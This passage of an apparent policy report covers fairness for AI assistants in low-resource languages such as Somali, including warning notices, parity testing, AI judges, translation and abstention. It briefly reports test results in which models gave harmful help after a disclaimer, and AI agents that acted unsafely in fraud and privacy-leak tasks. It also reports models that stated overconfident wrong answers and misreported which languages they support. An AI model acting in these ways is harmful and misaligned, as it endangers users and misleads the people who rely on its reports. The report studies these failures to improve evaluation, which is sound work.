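In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose general fairness duties that give language no special treatment. They argue that nobody can define a fair outcome in advance for a model with countless uses, so rules should require companies to gather and share information. Providers would study how their training decisions affect different groups and disclose which deployers use their models. Deployers would disclose which groups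 their users belong to, what people use the system for, and how it personalises its answers. They would also test the system before and after launch, on both real and artificial data, and let outsiders test it.

Knowing which model a product uses helps people check for errors in a weaker language. If the mother doubts the hospital assistant's answer, she might check it with a symptom app. But if both run on the same model, the app may well repeat the mistake, and she will take the agreement as confirmation. Researchers who find a Somali error in one product would also know which others to check.

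Deployers can record a user's language fairly easily, because the system can usually recognise it from the text without asking. But this information can be sensitive. If a small clinic reports that eleven families used its assistant in Somali, local people may be able to guess who they are. Raman and colleagues warn that collecting data about groups can expose people such as noncitizens to surveillance, and suggest sharing some of it only with auditors and public agencies.

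They also concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee anyone will act on it. They hope it will help users choose between models, which is realistic for someone comparing two chatbots at home. But a parent leaving hospital can't choose which model the hospital bought, so she needs the information as advice about what to do next.

### What informed consent requires of a notice

Doctors have long had to distinguish between telling patients something and enabling them to decide. Before an operation, a doctor should explain the main risks and alternatives, and the patient should be able to refuse. A signature on a form the patient couldn't read does not achieve this.

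The comparison suggests that a useful notice about an AI system must be one that users can understand, appear before they rely on an answer, say what could go wrong, and offer an alternative. "Quality may vary by language" meets almost none of these conditions. If it appears only in English, the people it concerns can't read it. Companies tend to put such sentences in the terms of use, which people accept weeks before they ask about a medicine. "Quality" could refer to clumsy grammar rather than wrong answers, and the sentence doesn't tell users what else they can do.

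Return to the children's hospital whose tests found serious errors in 9% of its Somali answers. Its notice could read, in Somali:

> This assistant sometimes makes serious mistakes in Somali. In our tests, about 9 in every 100 answers had one, such as the wrong amount of medicine. Before you give any medicine, call the number below and say "Somali". A nurse and an interpreter will check the answer with you. The call is free, day and night.

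The notice should appear directly above any answer about medicines, with a button that plays it aloud for parents who speak Somali but seldom read it. A professional should translate it, because a system that is unreliable in Somali may also garble the warning. The translation costs little, since the text changes only when the test results or the phone number do.

The notice leaves out that the English version is wrong only 4% of the time. That comparison matters to the hospital's managers, to regulators and to Somali community groups who want a better service, so the hospital should publish it. But a mother who can't use the English version gains little from knowing that it is better. She needs to know how often the Somali version is wrong, and she needs the phone line.

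A deployer that has done no testing can't give an error rate. It should say so directly, for example with "We have not checked how well this assistant works in Somali", rather than use a vague phrase like "may vary". If an organisation finds that sentence too embarrassing to display, it should probably reconsider whether to offer the service. A general chatbot can't connect a parent to a nurse, but it can tell them to ask a pharmacist, and it can tell US users that hospitals have to provide a free interpreter.

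Some people will not fully understand even a well-written notice. In the earlier study of consent to procedures, about a quarter of English speakers did not report full understanding. The hospital should therefore test its notice with a few Somali-speaking parents and ask them to explain, in their own words, what they would do next. If several say they would ask the assistant again, the hospital needs to rewrite the notice.

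The comparison with surgery is limited because a patient agrees to an operation once, after a conversation, while a parent may ask an assistant ten questions in an evening. If the same warning appears above every answer, even for a low-risk question about parking, she will probably stop reading it. The hospital therefore has to decide which answers are risky enough to need a warning.

### Do warnings change what people do?

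A warning can make users doubt a translation without stopping them from relying on it. In the museum study by Xiao and colleagues, visitors often relied on translations they doubted. The study didn't test warnings, but this finding is a good reason to think that a notice without an alternative would have little effect on the people who most need it. Visitors did become warier after experiencing the effect of an error, so a concrete example, such as "feeding tube" mistranslated as "test tube", may work better than a general statement about accuracy.

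People also interpret expressions of doubt differently in different languages. Rathi and colleagues found that participants were more likely to discount such expressions in Japanese than in English, and so to rely on the answer anyway. A phrase like "I think" may be taken as a warning in one language and as politeness in another. A hospital can't assume that a warning that works for English-speaking parents will work as well when translated into Somali.

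Relying less on the assistant can also do harm. Most of its Somali answers are right, and a parent who ignores a correct answer may do the wrong thing. A good warning makes people check the answers that are likely to be wrong and use the rest.

An example with invented numbers shows why a warning's placement matters. Suppose nine of 100 Somali answers contain a serious error. If a warning above every answer leads parents to call about a random 30% of them, the nurse gets 30 calls and catches about three errors. Now suppose 20 of the answers concern medicines and contain six of the nine errors, and the hospital puts its warning only on those. If parents call about 80% of them, the nurse gets 16 calls and catches about five errors. The nurse catches more errors with about half as many calls, but the narrower warning does nothing about the three errors in the other answers.

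The hospital could test its warning before relying on it. It could ask Somali-speaking volunteers to care for a fictional child, plant errors in some of the assistant's answers, and show half the volunteers the vague notice and half the specific one. It should count calls about wrong answers separately from calls about right ones. If a notice doubles both kinds of call, it has made people more nervous but no better at spotting errors.

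### Why the model's own doubts are not enough

A model's own expressions of doubt may not be an adequate substitute for a separate notice, because how readily a model expresses doubt seems to depend on the language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, its answers in each conversation had expressed. The researchers then reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tended to occur together.

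One scale runs from "candor", making the model's own uncertainty prominent, to "execution", giving a more polished and confident answer. Claude leaned furthest toward candor in Dutch and furthest toward execution in Indonesian, with English on the candor side and Arabic on the execution side. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so differences in what Dutch and Indonesian speakers asked about don't fully explain the gap.

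Opus 4.7 was also more open about its limitations than Opus 4.6, so a hospital that switches models could change how often parents see doubt expressed without meaning to.

The results are far from showing that Claude gives dangerous, overconfident advice in Indonesian. Anthropic chose conversations about subjective matters, such as whether to take a new job, and answers about doses may follow a different pattern. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude also did the labelling, and if it recognises hedging less well in some languages, part of the difference could come from the labels. The study covers the 20 most used languages on the service, so it is weak evidence about low-resource ones.

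Anthropic didn't measure how the differences affected users, and doesn't know what causes them. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, or that Claude may be following each language's conversational norms. In the second case, some of the variation may be desirable. For example, an Indonesian answer with fewer open admissions of doubt might seem normal to Indonesian readers.

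Even if Claude hedged equally often in every language, a deeper problem would remain, because it might not hedge when it is wrong. The scale measures only whether the model expresses doubt. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers can be wrong even when they express strong certainty, and that this happens more often in Mandarin than in English. A model that confuses two Somali words may have no indication of the error, and will present the wrong word as confidently as the right one.

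The hospital can learn from its tests that 9% of Somali answers contain serious errors. It could put that figure in the model's standing instructions and tell the model to warn parents, but the model might word the warning differently each time or leave it out. It is safer to have ordinary software display a fixed, professionally translated notice. The model should still flag its own uncertainty, for example by asking which of two medicines a parent means when that is unclear.

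### When a warning makes things worse

A warning leaves users to avoid the model's errors themselves, though they are the people least able to do so. A hospital can choose its model and hire a Somali translator, but a mother with a sick child and only a phone can't easily check what the model tells her. Organisations may also like warnings because they are cheap and can help in a lawsuit. A deployer that can fix a problem at reasonable cost, for example by paying for a stronger model, shouldn't be able to meet its duty just by warning users about the problem.

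A patient who gives informed consent to an operation accepts the risk of infection, but does not agree to let the surgeon use dirty instruments. Similarly, a mother who reads that the assistant makes mistakes has accepted, at most, the errors that remain after the hospital has taken proper care. This is a reason not to treat the notice as a waiver. The hospital still has reason to give it, because keeping quiet about any remaining errors would leave her less able to protect her child.

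Warnings can also lead people to stop using a service that is still their best option. Suppose that 20 of every 100 Somali-speaking parents would make a serious mistake with a medicine if they had no help in Somali, and that nine would with the assistant. A warning leads 30 of them to stop using it. The other 70 catch a third of the errors, perhaps by comparing the number in the answer with the number on the bottle, which a parent can do without reading English. If the 30 have no other help in Somali, they make about six serious mistakes and the 70 make about four, for a total of about ten, compared with nine if there had been no warning.

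The result changes if the 30 parents can call a nurse with an interpreter. If only 2% of those who call make a mistake, the total falls to about five. These figures are made up, but they show that much of a warning's value can come from the alternative it offers. A hospital that can't afford the phone line should be much less confident that its notice protects anyone.

An outdated warning can also put people off a service that has since improved. Claude models improved so much in Yoruba between October 2025 and November 2026 that a notice based on the older scores would now describe a far worse service than users get. A deployer should therefore review its notices whenever it changes the model, and remove those that no longer apply.

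The hardest case is the parent with no alternative, such as a Somali speaker using a free chatbot at midnight, far from a hospital and without a relative who reads English. Telling her that the answer may be wrong won't give her a better one, but it may lead her to check the number on the bottle, leave a non-urgent question until the pharmacy opens, or travel to the hospital if a symptom is frightening. She also has a claim to know how reliable the service is, even if she can do little with the information that night. Somali speakers can complain, organise or press for something better only if they know that the product fails them.

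## How can a deployer test whether a service is equally reliable across languages?

A hospital can tell parents how often its assistant makes serious mistakes in Somali only if someone has counted them. Parity testing counts these mistakes in each language and compares the results. The method below borrows from clinical trials. It requires questions, answers and people who can judge them, but not access to the model itself.

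### A procedure

The hospital starts by listing the languages that its patients' families speak. Registration records and interpreter bookings are a better guide than the assistant's logs. Parents who got poor answers in Somali may have stopped using the assistant, which would make demand for Somali look low in the logs.

The hospital then collects real tasks from nurse line calls and earlier chats, with names removed, to see what parents ask and how they phrase it. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) argue that a test should match the setting as well as the language. For example, developers testing an assistant that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog should ask about the subject as people in the Philippines encounter it. Questions about opioid doses or breathing trouble are rare, so a random sample might contain only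 two or three. The hospital should add more of them and report those results separately.

Next, bilingual experts score the answers. For discharge questions, this could be a Somali-speaking nurse, or a qualified translator working with a doctor. The graders will know an answer is in Somali, but the hospital can hide whether an AI or a person wrote it by mixing in answers from professionals. If an AI system has also scored the answers, the graders shouldn't see its scores. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which several governments kept the AI's scores on a separate sheet for this reason.

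Graders also differ in strictness. If one person grades the English answers and a stricter one grades the Somali answers, the hospital may find a gap that doesn't exist. It is better for the same bilingual people to grade the answers in both languages, and for a second person to score at least some of them independently.

Before anyone sees a score, the hospital writes down its non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall it will accept. Otherwise it can easily pick a margin that the system already meets. Clinicians and Somali-speaking parents should choose the margin together, based on the harm an error could cause. A shortfall of five percentage points may be reasonable for questions about wound care but far too large for questions about opioid doses.

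The hospital should report serious errors separately from average quality. Suppose graders give 95 answers the top score of 5 and five dangerous answers a 1, for an average of 4.8. A system with 80 perfect answers and 20 slightly clumsy ones that score 4 has the same average, but none of its answers would hurt anyone.

Finally, the hospital repeats the test whenever it changes the model or the standing instructions. It should keep its questions private, because a model trained on them may do better on them than on new ones. The provider could also change the model without the hospital noticing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety tests and found that statistical methods can detect such a change. For several of the tests, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score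 on the full test. A hospital could ask a similar short set every week and run the full test if the results shift. But the study did not compare languages, so a short set might miss a problem that affects only Somali.

### Three measures of parity

Let *e* be the serious-error rate in the language under test and *e*₀ the rate in the comparison language. A deployer can then use three measures:

- Absolute gap = *e* − *e*₀
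- Ratio of error rates = *e* ÷ *e*₀
- Minimum standard: *e* ≤ *m* in every language, where *m* is the highest error rate the deployer will accept

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two models. It has decided to accept a gap of up to 5 points, a ratio of up to 1.5 and an error rate of up to 6%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in English | 2% | 12% |
| Serious errors in Somali | 5% | 14% |
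| Absolute gap | 3 points (passes) | 2 points (passes) |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.5 (fails) | 1.17 (passes) |
| Minimum standard | Passes | Fails in both languages |

Model B scores better than model A on both the gap and the ratio, although it would give Somali speakers nearly three times as many serious errors and English speakers six times as many. Model A, which is better for everyone, scores better only on the minimum standard, so a deployer should apply that standard first.

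The minimum standard is not enough by itself, though. A model with serious errors in 0.5% of English answers and 6% of Somali ones would pass, even though Somali speakers face 12 times the risk. A high ratio between the two error rates is a useful sign that much better performance may be possible. But the ratio is unreliable when errors are rare. One error in 400 English answers and three in 400 Somali ones give a ratio of 3, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two rates is more stable and easier to interpret, since a gap of 3 percentage points means three extra serious errors in every 100 answers.

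The hospital also needs a realistic value for *m*. In the Seattle translation study, professional translators made errors that could affect care in 7% to 20% of sections, depending on the language. Under the same grading, they would have exceeded a 6% limit in all four languages. Grading some human work alongside the assistant's answers would show whether a limit is achievable.

Other measures suit systems that sort messages instead of answering them. Mukherjee and Mathew suggest dividing a system's F1 score in one language by its F1 score in English. They also suggest an equalized odds ratio, which compares two languages on how often the system catches what it should (true positives) and how often it raises false alarms. For each of these rates, the tester divides the lower of the two languages' figures by the higher, and the smaller result is the score. A score of 1 means both rates are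 the same in the two languages.

Suppose a tool catches 90% of urgent messages in English and 81% in Somali, and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless messages in English and 5% in Somali. Dividing each Somali rate by the English rate gives 0.9 for urgent messages caught and 0.5 for false alarms, and the tool's score is the lower of the two, 0.5. The score is low because Somali speakers get fewer false alarms, but the danger is in the urgent messages that the tool misses. A hospital should therefore report the two rates separately.

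### How many questions are enough?

A small test can easily make a service look equally reliable in two languages when it isn't. If the assistant makes five serious errors in 50 English answers and five in 50 Somali ones, the observed gap is zero, but the true error rate in Somali could plausibly be almost 10 percentage points higher than in English.

To work out how many questions it needs, the hospital has to choose two risks. With a one-sided 5% test, it has at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose Somali error rate is worse by the full margin or more. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of passing a system that is equally good in both languages. The number of questions per language is then approximately:

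*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*e*(1 − *e*) + *e*₀(1 − *e*₀)] ÷ *M*²

In the formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, and *M* is the margin. If the serious-error rate is 10% in both languages and the margin is 5 points, the test needs about 445 questions per language (6.18 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0025).

Suppose the hospital asks 445 questions in each language and finds 45 serious errors in English and 49 in Somali. The observed gap is 0.9 points, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 4.3 points. This is below 5, so the assistant passes in Somali. With 55 Somali errors, the gap would be 2.2 points and the upper limit about 5.7, so it would not pass. That result would leave open whether the assistant is unacceptably worse in Somali.

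The margin has a large effect because the formula squares it. A 2-point margin requires about 2,780 questions per language, more than six times as many. More languages also increase the total:

| Answers to grade in total | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| English and Somali | 890 | 5,560 |
| English and nine other languages | 4,450 | 27,800 |
| The same ten languages, with an 80% chance that all nine pass | 9,400 | 58,800 |

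The last row applies if the hospital plans to launch only when every language has passed. Even if the assistant is equally good in all nine languages, each has only an 80% chance of passing, so the chance that all nine pass could be as low as 13%. Testing about 940 questions per language would raise that chance to 80%.

These figures assume that the assistant is equally reliable in the two languages. If the Somali error rate is 12% and the English rate 10%, the hospital needs about 1,340 questions per language to have the same chance of a pass at the 5-point margin. Asking the same questions in both languages can reduce the number. If the error rates are equal and half of the errors in each language fall on questions that the assistant gets wrong in both, about 250 questions are enough. The questions need to be different, because asking 45 questions ten times each reveals little about questions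 the hospital didn't ask.

### Compared with what?

So far, the comparison has been with the same system in English. The hospital could instead compare the Somali assistant with a human professional or with whatever the parent would otherwise receive.

Error counts don't work for the last of these. An English discharge sheet has no translation errors, but a parent who can't read it learns nothing. The hospital would have to measure what parents understand, for example by asking them to explain what they would do at home. Suppose it does this with 1,000 parents in each group and finds that 9% of those using the Somali assistant would make a serious mistake:

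| Comparison | Parents who would make a serious mistake | Result for the Somali assistant, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant in English | 4% | 5 points worse, fails |
| A professional's Somali translation | 7% | 2 points worse, passes |
| An English sheet alone | 25% | 16 points better, passes easily |

The assistant is the same in all three rows, so the right comparison depends on the decision. If the hospital wants to know whether it treats its patients equally, it should compare the assistant's performance in Somali with its performance in English. If it plans to replace a translator with the assistant, it should compare the assistant with one. The English sheet is the right comparison only if the parent would otherwise get nothing better.

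That last comparison is also the easiest to abuse, because the hospital partly controls what parents would otherwise receive. A hospital that never calls interpreters could make almost any assistant look like an improvement. US hospitals have to offer qualified language help, so they should compare the assistant with that help, even if they don't currently provide it. This standard doesn't apply to a free chatbot used at midnight, when no interpreter is available.

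The language in which the test questions were first written can also affect the results. Yang and colleagues found that on medical questions originally written in English, most models did significantly worse in most other languages, even those with plenty of data. On questions originally written in Spanish, the differences among those well-resourced languages were smaller, so some of English's apparent advantage may come from using English questions. Low-resource languages lagged on both sets, so the original language of the questions doesn't fully explain their gap. The hospital can reduce the problem by having Somali speakers write some of the questions and translating those into English.

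### What translated tests miss

The cheapest way to test in Somali is to machine-translate English questions. *HealMed* shows how much this can affect the results. The researchers gave 14 models the same medical questions in the original machine translation and in one that two medical experts had corrected. They then subtracted any change in the English results, which averaged only 0.2 points.

Correcting the translations changed accuracy on the questions with fixed answers by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, more than in any of the better-resourced languages. These averages count rises and falls alike, because the corrections raised scores on some datasets and lowered them on others. A change of this size could use up a 5-point margin, so a model might pass or fail because of the translation.

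The shifts are surprising because the machine translations were already good. Experts rated them above 4.7 out of 5 on average and changed only about 1% of the words in Zulu. A single word can change the right answer, but some of the shift may be due to chance. Each language had about 600 fixed-answer questions across six datasets, and many of the models were weak in Zulu. If a model is partly guessing, small changes in wording can flip its answers, and averaging absolute shifts doesn't cancel this noise. The figures are therefore better evidence that such scores are unstable than that the translations were bad.

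For written answers, *HealMed* used an AI judge and found a more consistent pattern. Scores were higher with the machine-translated version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though the average shifts were only 0.06 to 0.12 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that the judge may favour the literal wording of machine translation. If so, a machine-translated test could make a system look slightly better than real users would find it.

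Even a perfectly translated test covers only what its writers thought to ask. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test written in the West and translated into Hindi may include few questions about it. Customs also affect what users ask. A Somali-speaking mother might ask whether her teenage son can take all his tablets after sunset during Ramadan, which an English question set probably wouldn't include.

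Laws also differ between countries. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test that asked models for help copying protected works. One prompt concerned a T. S. Eliot poem whose copyright had already expired in Canada. The Canadian team, which was testing Cantonese for Hong Kong immigrants there, pointed out that the request was no longer improper.

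Translated questions also tend to use standard language, while real users often mix languages. A Somali-speaking parent in Seattle might write a Somali sentence containing "Tylenol" and "ER" and spell some words by ear. Language mixing also affects grading. A Thai clinician who advised the *HealMed* team explained that Thai doctors keep many medical terms in English because no standard Thai version exists, while a Japanese clinician preferred Japanese for most terms. Graders need to know whom an answer is for, because a Thai parent may not understand an English term that is clear to a Thai doctor.

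### Can an AI judge do the grading?

A model that grades a parity test may itself be weak in the language being tested, such as Somali. Deployers will be tempted to use one because grading takes most of the time in such a test.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in languages other than English. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages and checked it against human judgments only in English, where it was least likely to fail. Eight papers had no such comparison, including three that covered low-resource languages.

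The review also describes a study of GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages. When human graders disagreed, GPT-4 tended to choose the higher score, especially in low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. A judge with this bias would hide the gap in reliability between languages that a deployer is trying to measure. Newer judges are probably better, but a deployer can't assume that this bias has gone.

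When the *HealMed* team compared its AI judge with medical experts on the same answers, the average scores, out of 5, were:

| Language | Medical experts | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 |
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 |

The judge rated the answers about equally good in all three languages, but the experts rated them much better in Japanese than in Thai. Different experts graded each language, so part of that gap could come from some grading more strictly than others. Still, a deployer that used only the judge would have reported near-perfect parity and had no reason to look further.

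An AI judge can still save work if people check it in every language. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The hospital could have people grade 100 Somali answers and compare the results with the judge's. It should count serious errors the judge missed separately from false alarms, because people can review every answer the judge flags but won't see the ones it wrongly passes.

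### What if a deployer can't afford this?

The full test is expensive. Suppose two people each spend five minutes on every answer and earn $60 an hour. Grading a total of 890 answers in English and Somali would then cost about $8,900, and using a 2-point margin would raise the cost to about $55,600. A large hospital can pay $8,900, but a clinic with three doctors probably can't, especially if it has to repeat the test with every new model.

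Hospitals that send children home with similar instructions could cut the cost of testing by writing one set of questions together, having Somali-speaking clinicians check it once, and dividing the grading. Public test sets such as Cohere's *Global MMLU* are already available, but exam questions are weak evidence of how well a system handles discharge advice. Samiksha, a test for India, is closer to what a hospital needs. Bhatia and colleagues explain that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed it with community health workers, who knew which words people use for their symptoms and how long they want answers to be.

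Providers are best placed to run large tests because one result can serve thousands of customers. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The signatories agreed to test their models in multiple languages, but the commitments are voluntary. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and let independent researchers test the models. A provider chooses what it tests and reports, so a hospital has good reason to want independent results as well.

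The government network that issued the guidance on automated testing has run several joint exercises, two of which compared languages in detail. In the earlier of these, Vij and colleagues tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Human graders found an average of 85% of answers acceptable for one model and 74% for the other, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of English. The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

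The more recent exercise, which Seah and colleagues reported in January 2026, seems to be the network's latest comparison across languages. It tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for fraud and leaks of private information in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. One agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. English was safer overall for the first agent but not for the second. Two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient.

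Each agent had only 156 tasks per language, so a difference between two languages could be off by about 11 points in either direction. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, and they don't show how well a model explains wound care. They are still useful to a small deployer because the translated prompts from the earlier exercise are public and the reports explain what went wrong with the grading. The network's next guidance will focus on agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The article also summarises advice from France's AI evaluation institute that testers with little money should decide what the result is for and start with a light test.

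A small clinic can detect a very bad system with a short test. If 10 of the first 20 Somali answers contain serious errors, the true rate is almost certainly above 30%, and the clinic can stop testing. But 20 answers without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the clinic would need 59 answers without a serious error, and even a system with a true rate of 1% would fail that test almost half the time. Checking 59 answers is manageable if the clinic limits the test to its most dangerous task, such as answering questions about medicine doses, and relies on shared results for other tasks.

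## When should a deployer restrict a service in a weaker language?

If testing shows that a hospital's assistant makes too many serious mistakes in Somali, the hospital has more choices than leaving the Somali version alone or switching it off. From mildest to strictest, its main options are:

| Option | Main cost | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger model for Somali | Higher price, sometimes slower answers | The hospital |
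| Translate through English and back | Errors from two extra translations | Parents |
| Remove high-risk functions, such as dosing advice | Parents have to get this help elsewhere | Parents and the nurses who take their calls |
| Have a person review answers or take over | Staff time and delay | The hospital and parents who wait |
| Decline requests when the system is unsure | Some correct answers are lost | Parents |
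| Withdraw the language | All the help the service gave | Parents |

Stricter options tend to shift the burden from the hospital to the parents. Withdrawing the service costs the hospital little and may look legally safe, so a hospital could easily do it too early.

### Changing the model

Using a stronger model for one language may cost less than it seems. Suppose one conversation in 100 is in Somali and uses twice as many tokens as one in English. If the stronger model costs five times as much per token, using it only for Somali raises the hospital's total bill by about 8%.

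The replacement model may not need to be larger. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models of broadly similar size, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. The eight built on a model called Qwen3.8 were 13.6 to 17.8 percentage points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while the other 17 lost only 2.9 to 5.7 points. In German and Spanish, the choice of base model made little difference. A hospital should therefore try other models before it restricts any service for Somali speakers.

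### Translating through English

The hospital could also translate each Somali question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. The model then works in its best language, and an English-speaking nurse can read the conversation. But each translation can add errors. The method is worthwhile only if the two translations add fewer errors than the model avoids by working in English, as *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2025) points out.

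Suppose a model that answers parents' questions gets 20% wrong in Somali and 5% wrong in English. The deployer could translate the questions into English and the answers back into Somali. If translation spoils 4% of the questions and 8% of the answers, about 16% of the answers parents receive will contain an error, which is better than 20%. But if the model got only 8% wrong in Somali, translating would make the service worse, because the two translations alone would spoil about 12% of answers.

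Alhanai and colleagues tested the first half of this process in 11 African languages. They took exam questions that people had translated into those languages, machine-translated them back into English, and compared models' scores on the two versions. Models trained mostly on English, such as Llama 3 and Phi 3, typically gained 20% to 30% on three of the tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained 10% or less in most languages and sometimes did better with the African-language version. These models are old, but the pattern makes sense because a model that already works well in a language gains less from translation.

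Translation can still help a lot in languages with almost no digital text. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) built a translation system for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. Three OpenAI models did far worse on exam questions in Inuktitut than in English. Translating the questions into English first recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy by 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for the newer GPT-5.

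Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so the models never had to write an answer in the user's language, which is probably harder. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven tasks in 14 African languages and found translation from English or French into those languages notably difficult, because the model has to write the language as well as understand it. The Inuktitut system also scored lower when translating from English than into it. That gap was large on a score that compares words and phrases, which penalizes languages with very long words, but much smaller on one that mainly compares characters.

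Translation into English can also lose information that the model needs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged 18% of claims correctly in Romanian and 51% after machine translation into English, but 80% when the material was in English from the start. In *CulturALL* (2026), translating questions rooted in local culture into English lowered accuracy by about 8 points. A Somali parent's question about a traditional remedy could lose information in the same way if English has no word for the remedy.

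Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, argue that translation can never be an appropriate general solution, however good it becomes. They are probably right about questions that depend on culture, but that is a weak reason to reject translation for explaining when to change a bandage. Zamir and colleagues recommend translation only for languages with up to about 5 million words of web text. For languages with more, they prefer to train an existing model further. They did this for Chichewa and Māori, and their small Chichewa model slightly outperformed a general model almost seven times its size. Somali probably has enough text for this, although a hospital would need a provider or university to do the work.

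If a US hospital's system writes its answers in English and then translates them, the answers are clearly machine translations, so the rule that a qualified translator must review critical text would apply to advice about doses.

### Removing functions and handing over to a person

If no available model is good enough at everything, the hospital can keep the Somali assistant for appointments and wound care but send questions about medicines to a nurse with an interpreter. The system then has to recognise these questions in Somali, where it is weak.

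Recognising the subject of a message seems easier than judging whether it is dangerous. In tests by Du and colleagues, models identified the topic of a text about as well in other languages as in English, but their accuracy on one test of spotting toxic text fell by 37 points in Swahili. Spotting toxic text differs from spotting a medical emergency, and the study did not include Somali. Still, it would be safer to send every message about medicines to the nurse than to let the assistant pick out the risky ones. A large button marked "medicines" would avoid much of the problem.

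Human review can also let a deployer offer a language it otherwise couldn't. Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami adopted an AI tool in 2023 that drafts English replies to patients' messages. The hospital has since become one of the first to use the Spanish version, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Not 'built in a vacuum'*. A clinician reviews and can edit each draft before sending it, but this is a safeguard only if the clinician reads Spanish well.

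Handing questions over to a person is more practical for some deployers than others. A hospital that sends home one Somali-speaking family a week can have a nurse answer all of the family's questions about medicines. A company whose chatbot gets thousands of such questions a day probably can't have a person answer them all, so it may have to decline some.

### Declining when the system is unsure

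A model can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. This is in principle the most precise way to restrict a service, since parents lose only the doubtful answers. However, models are worse at recognising their own errors in the languages where they make more of them.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how well models decide when to withhold an answer in different languages. Existing methods for making that decision performed up to 20.5% worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When asked how confident it was, one model gave almost the same number, such as 0.8, for nearly every question in the low-resource languages. Having models criticise their own answers in several related languages before deciding whether to give them improved decisions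 in low-resource languages by up to 9.2%. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, used agreement across languages in a similar way and found larger gains in Bengali than in English, though the results varied by model.

To stay reliable in a weaker language, a system might have to decline many more questions. The most recent figures come from Du and colleagues, who found the confidence level above which 95% of each decision model's English answers were right. At that level, the models answered 85% of the English questions on average. At the same level in Tamil, they answered 80% of the questions, and only 90% of those answers were right. To get back to 95%, they could answer only 60%.

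For every 1,000 Tamil questions, the English setting therefore gives about 800 answers, 80 of them wrong. The stricter setting gives about 600 answers, 30 of them wrong. It prevents 50 wrong answers but withholds 150 right ones, so 200 more questions go unanswered. If every missing answer does the same harm, the stricter setting is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as no answer. That is plausible for questions about medicine doses but not for questions about visiting hours.

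Setting the right level for each language takes little data. With 200 checked examples per language, accuracy on new questions averaged 94.7%. But these models only choose from fixed options. An assistant that writes its own Somali sentences has no single probability for the hospital to check, so its confidence is harder to measure.

Telling a model to decline when unsure can also make it decline too often. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), researchers warned models that some mathematics problems might have no solution. The multilingual models spotted the unsolvable problems about equally well in English, French and Greek, but wrongly declined more of the solvable ones in French and Greek than in English.

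Without a firm limit, models tend to answer rather than decline. Mukherjee and colleagues gave five leading models tasks in about 200 languages and explicitly allowed them to refuse. The models usually attempted more than 94% of the tasks, though many of the results were wrong. Their descriptions of their own abilities were also unreliable. When the researchers asked Llama 4 Maverick in 20 different ways which languages it supported, it listed anywhere from 1 to 183. A hospital should therefore set the limits itself, using its own test results.

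### Products with language limits

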